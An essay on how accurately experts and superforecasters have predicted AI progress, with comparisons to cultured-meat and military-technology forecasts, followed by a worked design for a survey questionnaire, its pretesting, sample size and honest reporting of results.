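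Events since 2023 have made the 2016 survey look less accurate too. Its researchers expected AI to prove new theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals in 2066. That date couldn't count against them in 2023, because AI hadn't yet reached the milestone. But in November 2026 Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Levent Alpoge and the AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. The 2066 date was about forty years too late, a far bigger error than any the 2023 review could have found.

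### One year of forecasts, question by question

The AI Digest survey is a better test of short-range judgement, because all its questions had a deadline at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| What people forecast | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
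| SWE-bench Verified, real software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

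These errors are small for FrontierMath and RE-Bench and large for revenue and hacking. The median was too high on two questions, software repairs and public concern. If the group had seen the true results at the start of the year, presented as forecasts, the typical respondent would have called the revenue figure much too ambitious and the public concern figure not ambitious enough.

The explanations also differ from question to question. Some respondents expected companies not to report high hacking scores, to avoid scrutiny. For revenue, the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure, which may have lowered their answers. Epoch AI calculates that a correct starting figure, combined with the fast end of people's usual growth assumptions, would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion, so most of the error came from growth that nearly everyone thought implausible.

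The date people answered also mattered. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was running, and the model scored 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* points out that this score already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Ratings collected in early December 2024 and in January 2025 could differ because of the announcement alone.

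Survey respondents also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for help with biological, chemical and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score of these medians is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to call the group bad at this, but they do show that a group that forecasts test scores well may not forecast danger ratings well.

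Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the survey than those who expected them by 2030, but the difference was small enough to be chance. A person's long-range outlook was therefore a poor guide to how much to trust their forecast for the coming year.

### Eighteen months in which most forecasts were too cautious

In October 2026 Todd reviewed a year and a half of forecasts by different groups. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, and not by much. Things they said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen. An engineer with a one-year tolerance band would have correctly rated such a forecast "about right", while one with a three-month band would often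 have correctly rated it "too ambitious".

As a member of the LEAP panel, Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, again well above the panel's average, and AI reached 53% a year early. Most forecasters expected AI to have an 80% success rate on three-hour software tasks by the end of 2026, and it reached that rate in April.

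He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent speed-up would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When progress is steady, the same amount of improvement that raises a score from 2% to 4% may later raise it from 10% to 20%, but it is easy to expect a rise from 10% to only 12%. An engineer who makes this mistake will call many correct forecasts too ambitious just before scores start to rise quickly.

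Todd's review is limited because he chose which forecasts to include and had already argued, in March 2025, that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The test scores are also not independent evidence, since one better model can raise all of them at once. But Todd counts his own misses, and the result is hard to dismiss because several groups missed in the same direction by wide margins.

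Other checks found a less uniform pattern. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and specialists. Of its 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and they cover subjects such as renewable energy, nuclear weapons and AI test scores, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, which covers an earlier contest with cash prizes, found that forecasters underestimated progress on test scores, unlike progress on other measures such as computing power.

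Even on AI, forecasters have sometimes been too early. In August 2025, Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought it plausible that AI would be completing eight-hour software tasks half the time by then. Instead, the length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, only somewhat faster than the historical 210 days. Someone who rated the eight-hour forecast "too ambitious" at the start of 2025 would have been right, even though most forecasts in that period were too cautious.

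### A date that moved back and forth

The AI Futures Project's changing forecasts show how quickly a rating can become outdated. In December 2025, its model gave May 2031 as a typical date for AI that could do nearly all software development alone. Kokotajlo's own median for a similar milestone was late 2029. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median to mid-2028. Using a one-year tolerance band, he would have rated a mid-2028 forecast too ambitious at the end of 2025 and about right a few months later.

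The largest change came in November 2026, when the update's authors all forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given even odds that it would arrive before 2029. Mowshowitz records that Eli Lifland's median was then about 2030.

Their main reason was a report by METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because AI was helping. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive one, had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. Judged against this evidence, that forecast was too cautious. But the new date of 2027 is still a forecast, so it doesn't prove that anyone who called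 2027 too ambitious was wrong.

Many people also changed their minds because of the same report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the people who issue these warnings as a small world and notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in the METR report. One sceptic of a rapid intelligence explosion complained that the report "is missing too much". If ten forecasters move their dates after reading one document, a survey will record ten changed ratings, but these provide much less evidence than ten independent judgements would.

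### When forecasts came too early

Cultured meat is the clearest case of the opposite error. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* collects 273 predictions, most of them from companies and a handful of researchers. Almost nobody who looked more than seven years ahead got the date of the first sale right. Some of the ten successful predictions were correct only if read literally. In December 2018, for example, the company Aleph Farms said its product would not be on sale for "at least two years", which was true but could also be read as a promise that it would be on sale soon afterwards. The first sale by any company, of chicken nuggets in a Singapore restaurant, came in December 2020, and the maker sold them at a loss.

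These forecasts were not a random sample, and the pandemic may have delayed some products. But the errors all went one way, so an expert who was strongly suspicious of company forecasts in general would have done very well. The same suspicion would have misled her about AI, where company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and most outsiders were too cautious. Both groups of leaders had something to sell, so that alone is evidently a poor guide to how far off a forecast will be.

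Suspicion of ambitious forecasts can also go too far within a single field. The research group Rethink Priorities produced a more cautious forecast of cultured meat in 2022. In *Rethinking the Future of Cultured Meat*, two outside evaluators, one of them a biologist in the field, argue that it was probably too pessimistic. They attribute this to the small number of forecasters, the lack of discussion among them, the method of averaging and an error in the units. It isn't yet clear who is right, but a forecast can be too cautious even in a field with a long record of excessive optimism.

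The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a prominent sceptic in his field, publicly grades his own predictions every year. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026* (Brooks, 2026) adds five for the decade to the start of 2036. One is that the dexterity of humanoid robots in practical use will "remain pathetic compared to human hands" beyond that date. For self-driving cars, he proposes tracking how often people have to intervene, because he says that will determine whether the business is profitable. He would presumably rate a forecast of nimble household humanoids by 2032 "too ambitious", and it is too early to tell whether he would be right. His measures concern robots and cars in use, so a single impressive demonstration wouldn't prove him wrong.

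The same distinction explains how people can look at AI in late 2026 and reach opposite conclusions about past forecasts. Naam compared company data with extrapolations of METR's trend and found that the data fell far short. He also finds that the *AI 2027* scenario overestimated progress on real research tasks. An engineer who had rated those forecasts "too ambitious" would be right about ordinary research work but wrong about test scores.

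The evidence only partly supports the view that forecasters underestimate what AI can do and overestimate how soon people will use it. In its favour, Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on employment or economic growth by now, and that there have been none. But even enthusiasts underestimated revenue, which depends on use. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies had $100 billion by July.

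### How strict is the grading?

The way researchers grade forecasts can also make a field's record look good or bad. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti graded 81 forecasts from the 1990s for the year 2020, taken from five sources, including an adventure novel. Assessors scored each forecast from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"), with partial credit in between. When assessors disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

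That is a remarkable result for forecasts made two or three decades ahead. In an earlier study by Fye and colleagues, which Kott and Perconti mention, only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. But the two studies used different rules. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as correct if the event missed the predicted year by no more than 30% of the forecast period. A forecast made in 1995 for 2020 looks 25 years ahead, so the event could come up to seven and a half years early or late.

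Suppose the technology arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as true, because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the technology came fifteen years early. If it arrived in 2025 instead, the verdicts would be reversed. Kott and Perconti treat 2020 as a deadline, while Fye and colleagues treat it as a best guess.

When forecasts are scored against a deadline, a very cautious one can get full marks. An expert in 1995 who called the first forecast "not ambitious enough" would have been right, but its score of 1 would make it look fine. Kott and Perconti also didn't count important technologies that appeared without being predicted, which they regard as a serious gap. Their 0.76 therefore shows that the forecasters seldom expected too much by 2020, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they expected enough.

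Their rules were also lenient about adoption, because a tested system counted even if no army had bought it in quantity. The subject of the forecast still made a large difference. Forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Kott and Perconti cite a similar gap in forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, where about 80% of those on computers and communication were correct but fewer than half of the others were.

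### Why can't a researcher just correct for the bias?

AI experts were too cautious in 2025 and 2026, but this doesn't justify moving every panel's expected date a few years earlier. The 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI asked the same questions of the same kind of researcher, yet a correction based on one round would have been wrong for the other. By 2023, milestones from the 2016 round had arrived early as often as late, while every scored milestone from the 2022 round had come early. A correction based on AI forecasts would also have made the cultured-meat dates even less accurate.

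The researcher would also need to know how errors in dates affect ratings. If engineers follow the basic rule, central dates that are too late lead directly to extra "too ambitious" answers. But someone who rates by probability might have the right median and still reject a forecast that comes true, because her cut-offs are high. Someone else might expect the capability ten years too late and still answer "about right", because he allows a wide margin. A study of people's dates wouldn't reveal either mistake, and correcting the dates wouldn't fix it.

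In the panel of fifty, thirty engineers answered "too ambitious". If they had a well-specified test in mind, the recent record of AI forecasts is a reason to suspect that many of them are too cautious. If they were thinking of ordinary projects in ordinary firms, Naam's comparison is a reason to take their doubts seriously. A researcher who didn't ask which they meant can't tell whether to move the panel's date earlier, later or not at all.

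## What does a sound questionnaire look like?

A researcher can avoid much of this uncertainty by defining the project in the questionnaire and asking people to explain their ratings. The questionnaire below does both for the running example. It contains one statement about one capability, and a computer randomly assigns each respondent one target date: the end of 2028, 2030 or 2035.

### The questionnaire

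> Screen 1
>
> We will show you one forecast about AI and ask what you think of it. In this survey, "ambitious" refers only to how much a forecast predicts and how soon, not to whether the result would be good or bad. You can call a forecast too ambitious even if you hope it comes true.
>
> Screen 2
>
> "By the end of [2028 / 2030 / 2035], an AI system will have completed at least 80% of month-long software projects in a published test without human help."
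>
> A month-long project takes an experienced engineer who is new to the code about 167 working hours. The test must include at least twenty such projects. People may write the instructions but may not help after the work begins. The forecast can come true even if hardly any firms use AI this way.
>
> Think of the date by which you consider this as likely as not to have happened. Compared with your date, is the forecast:
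>
> - Too ambitious (my date is more than a year later)
> - About right (my date is within a year, earlier or later)
> - Not ambitious enough (my date is more than a year earlier)
> - Already achieved (an AI system has done this)
> - Never (AI will probably never do this)
> - Cannot judge (I don't know enough about the subject)
>
> Screen 3
>
> How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that this will have happened by the end of [same year]?
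>
> Screen 4
>
> What is the main reason for your rating? Please answer in a sentence or two.
>
> Screen 5
>
> By the end of which year do you think this is as likely as not to have happened?
>
> Screen 6
>
> Which describes your work best: AI research, software engineering or something else?

People who answer "already achieved" skip the third and fifth screens, and the fourth asks them which system they have in mind. Those who answer "never" skip the fifth, and those who answer "cannot judge" go straight to the last screen. Half the respondents see "not ambitious enough" first instead of "too ambitious", because answer order can affect the result.

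The definitions in brackets are based on each person's central date and a tolerance band of one year, so the researcher doesn't have to estimate the band afterwards. But people have to think of a date before they can rate the forecast, which makes the format somewhat slower. Some people will also ignore the definitions. The probability question helps to identify them, since anyone who answers "too ambitious" and then gives the forecast a 70% chance has contradicted themselves.

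The statement is about what AI has shown it can do. A ministry that cares more about jobs might want to know when such systems will be widely used. It would need a different statement, such as "By the end of 2030, at least half of software firms with 100 or more employees will have used an AI system to complete a month-long project without human help." The researcher would then delete the note about the test and the sentence about firms.

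### One date per person, or all three?

The researcher could instead ask everyone to rate all three dates. This makes comparisons between the dates more precise, because differences between people no longer add noise to them. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a survey experiment about automated nuclear weapons, cites a 2021 study by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in support of this kind of design. They found that standard errors were 20% to 58% lower when the same people were asked under each condition than when different people were. Achieving the same precision by recruiting more people would take about 1.6 to 5.7 times as many respondents, which may be impossible in a small field.

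The first rating may affect the second. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (2026) shows that when half the respondents see the two versions in one order and half in the reverse order, the combined answers give the right average difference if this carryover is equal in both orders. It probably isn't equal for target dates. If the first date acts as an anchor, people who see 2030 first will think of earlier dates when they rate 2035, and so call it "too ambitious" less often. People who see 2035 first will think of later dates, and so call 2030 "too ambitious" more often. Both errors exaggerate the difference between the two statements' ratings.

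People who want to appear consistent might repeat their first answer, which would have the opposite effect. The same paper cites large experiments in which repeated questions produced smaller effects than single ones. It also warns against using a test for carryover to decide whether to combine the answers, because the resulting confidence intervals can be too narrow.

The first number people see can strongly affect their answers. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked Spanish adults whether they would accept lower consumption in return for perfect health. The first question proposed a cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random, and the second proposed a larger or smaller cut depending on the answer. The share willing to give up more than a quarter of their consumption was 46% among people who started at 12.5%, 60%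 among those who started at 25% and 69% among those who started at 50%.

Each extra ten points in the first proposal raised the figure people then named by about three to four points, while the second proposal had no clear effect. The highest starting figure had less influence on people with a university education, so experts may be less influenced too. But few people have ever decided what they would give up for perfect health, whereas many engineers will have some idea of when AI might do their work.

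Showing each person only one date prevents carryover, but that date can still act as an anchor. If dates are assigned at random, the researcher can measure the anchoring effect from the years people name on the fifth screen. For example, if the average year named is two years later in the group that saw 2035 than in the group that saw 2028, the seven-year difference in target dates shifted people's own dates by two years, or about 29% of that difference.

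### Rating first, probability second

People asked for both a probability and a rating may base their second answer on their first. *Order Matters* (Phillot and Rosenblatt-Wisch, 2024) tested a similar pair of questions in a survey of finance chiefs at Swiss companies. One question asked for the inflation rate they expected in two years, and the other asked them to divide 100% among eight ranges of inflation. From late 2014 to 2017, a computer chose the order of the questions at random.

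When the simple forecast came first, 81.6% of people gave a figure consistent with their probabilities. That share fell to 75.3% when the probabilities came first, and most of the inconsistent forecasts were then too high. The order changed the simple forecasts but hardly affected the probabilities, which were also more accurate.

This supports asking for the rating first, because the simpler answer seems to be the one that the other question can distort. The evidence is indirect, since a rating isn't a numerical forecast. The survey also let people go back and change their answers. A researcher who wants people's first reaction to the forecast should prevent that and put the two questions on separate screens.

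### Asking people to think aloud

Before sending out the questionnaire, the researcher should watch a few people fill it in. Survey researchers call this *cognitive interviewing*. *Cognitive Interviewing*, a University of Michigan guide, describes it as in-depth interviews with a small, deliberately chosen group, usually to find problems before the main survey. ESPAI's test respondents took the survey while saying aloud what they thought the questions meant and how they chose their answers.

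For this questionnaire, the interviewer might ask what would have to happen for the forecast to come true, what counts as human help, and how the person chose between "too ambitious" and "about right". If an engineer says, "Too ambitious, because my clients would never trust it," she has overlooked the sentence about firms. If several others overlook it too, the researcher should move that sentence into the statement.

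In *Sample Size for Cognitive Interview Pretesting*, Blair and Conrad (2011) examined how many interviews it takes to find the problems in a questionnaire. They deliberately damaged 60 survey questions and had ten interviewers, who didn't know what the flaws were, test them on 90 people. The interviews revealed 210 different problems. Blair and Conrad then drew random sets of these interviews to see how many problems a smaller test would have found. On average, five interviews found fewer than a quarter of the problems, ten found about a third, twenty found half, and fifty found 80%. Small tests found a larger share of the serious problems than of the minor ones.

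They also give a formula for a single problem. If it affects a share *q* of people, and the interviewer notices it with probability *r* when it occurs, the chance of finding it at least once in *n* interviews is

1 − (1 − *qr*)ⁿ.

Suppose one engineer in three misunderstands "without human help" and the interviewer notices the misunderstanding 60% of the time. Ten interviews have an 89% chance of revealing the problem. If only one engineer in ten misunderstands the phrase, the chance falls to 46%, and twenty interviews raise it to 71%. A sensible plan is to interview ten people, correct the wording and interview ten more. A questionnaire with one forecast has fewer places for mistakes than one with 60 damaged questions, but every result depends on that forecast.

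One purpose of the question about reasons is to reveal misunderstandings that remain despite careful preparation. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute worked with other experts to define a threefold acceleration in AI progress for a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. The written reasons still suggested that some participants had understood the terms differently. The AI experts generally assumed that such an acceleration meant AGI, while the superforecasters were divided.

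### How many people for each date?

The answer depends on how precise the shares need to be. *Minimum sample size for developing a multivariable prediction model*, a paper on statistical methods, gives a formula for estimating several shares at once:

*n* = *c* × *s*(1 − *s*) / *e*².

Here *s* is a share, *e* is the margin of error and *c* is a number that increases with the number of possible answers. A share of 50% requires the most people, so it is the safe value to assume. At the usual 95% confidence level, *c* is 3.84 for a single share, 5.73 for three and 6.96 for six. To estimate all six shares to within 10 percentage points, the researcher would need about 175 people for each date, or about 700 to estimate them to within 5 points.

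That formula is cautious. Fitzpatrick and Scott (1987) proved in *Quick Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* that, for small error rates, the chance that at least one true share falls outside its margin of error is no more than about twice the chance for a single share. A researcher who wants to be 95% sure of all the shares can therefore use the 97.5% margin for one share. A margin of 10 points then requires only about 130 people per date.

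Three dates would then require 390 respondents. At ESPAI's 2023 response rate of 15%, the researcher would have to invite 2,600 people. Reminders help. Grace reports a response rate of 8–9% for some early batches of invitations in 2022, compared with about 17% after several reminders. She also kept the invitation vague, describing the subject in 2023 as "the future of AI progress". An invitation that quoted the forecast might attract people who already had strong feelings about it.

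A panel of fifty engineers is too small to divide among several dates. If everyone rated the same date, the margin of error for all the shares would be about 16 points. With three dates and about 17 people for each, it would rise to 27 points, so a researcher with a panel this small should ask only about the date that matters most.

### Reporting the results

*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires members of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) to publish the exact wording of each question, along with any earlier text that might have influenced the answers. They must also say who paid for the survey, when and how they recruited people, and how many human responses they received, because the code doesn't count AI-generated answers as coming from participants.

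AAPOR requires members to release subgroup sizes, and the figures needed to calculate a response rate, only on request. Putting them next to the results is more helpful. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, lists the number of answers, the mean, the median and a confidence interval for every group and form of question. In one row, 248 AI researchers' answers have a mean of 2074 and a median of about 2050, so readers can see that some very late dates raised the mean.

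The following model report uses invented figures. It covers the people who saw the 2030 date, and the researcher would publish a table in the same format for those who saw 2028 and those who saw 2035.

The questionnaire includes the statement "By the end of 2030, an AI system will have completed at least 80% of month-long software projects in a published test without human help." The full questionnaire, with its definitions and instructions, is in the appendix.

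| Invented results | Everyone | AI researchers | Software engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number invited | 900 | 400 | 500 |
| Number who answered (response rate) | 135 (15%) | 75 (19%) | 60 (12%) |
| Too ambitious | 60% | 52% | 70% |
| About right | 20% | 24% | 15% |
| Not ambitious enough | 8% | 12% | 3% |
| Already achieved | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Never | 5% | 4% | 7% |
| Cannot judge | 4% | 4% | 3% |
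| Median probability of arrival by the end of 2030 | 35% | 40% | 30% |
| Answered "too ambitious" and named 2032 | 33% | 36% | 30% |

The separate columns matter because AI researchers were more likely to reply and less likely to call the forecast too ambitious. If the researcher weighted each group by the number invited, the share calling it too ambitious would rise from 60% to 62%. The 18-point gap between the groups is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 34 points.

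These calculations treat the respondents as a random sample of their groups. If the respondents had volunteered through social media, AAPOR would allow a margin of error only with a detailed description of the statistical model used to calculate it.

### A misleading headline

A newspaper might report these results as "60% of experts reject the forecast". The percentage is correct, but many readers would conclude that most experts don't expect AI to do month-long software projects in the near future.

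Of the 81 people who answered "too ambitious", 45 named 2032, so they think the forecast is only two years too early. Another 42 answered "about right", "not ambitious enough" or "already achieved". Together, that makes 87 of the 135, or 64%, who think AI is at least as likely as not to reach the threshold by the end of 2032. A better headline would be:

> Most experts in survey say 2030 is too early for AI to do month-long software projects, but 64% expect it by 2032

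The article should add that 135 of the 900 people invited answered, and that "expect" means giving at least an even chance. If the misleading headline came from the survey's own sponsor, AAPOR's code would require the researcher to correct it in a place as similar as possible to the original, so an error in a press release should be corrected in another press release rather than in an appendix note.
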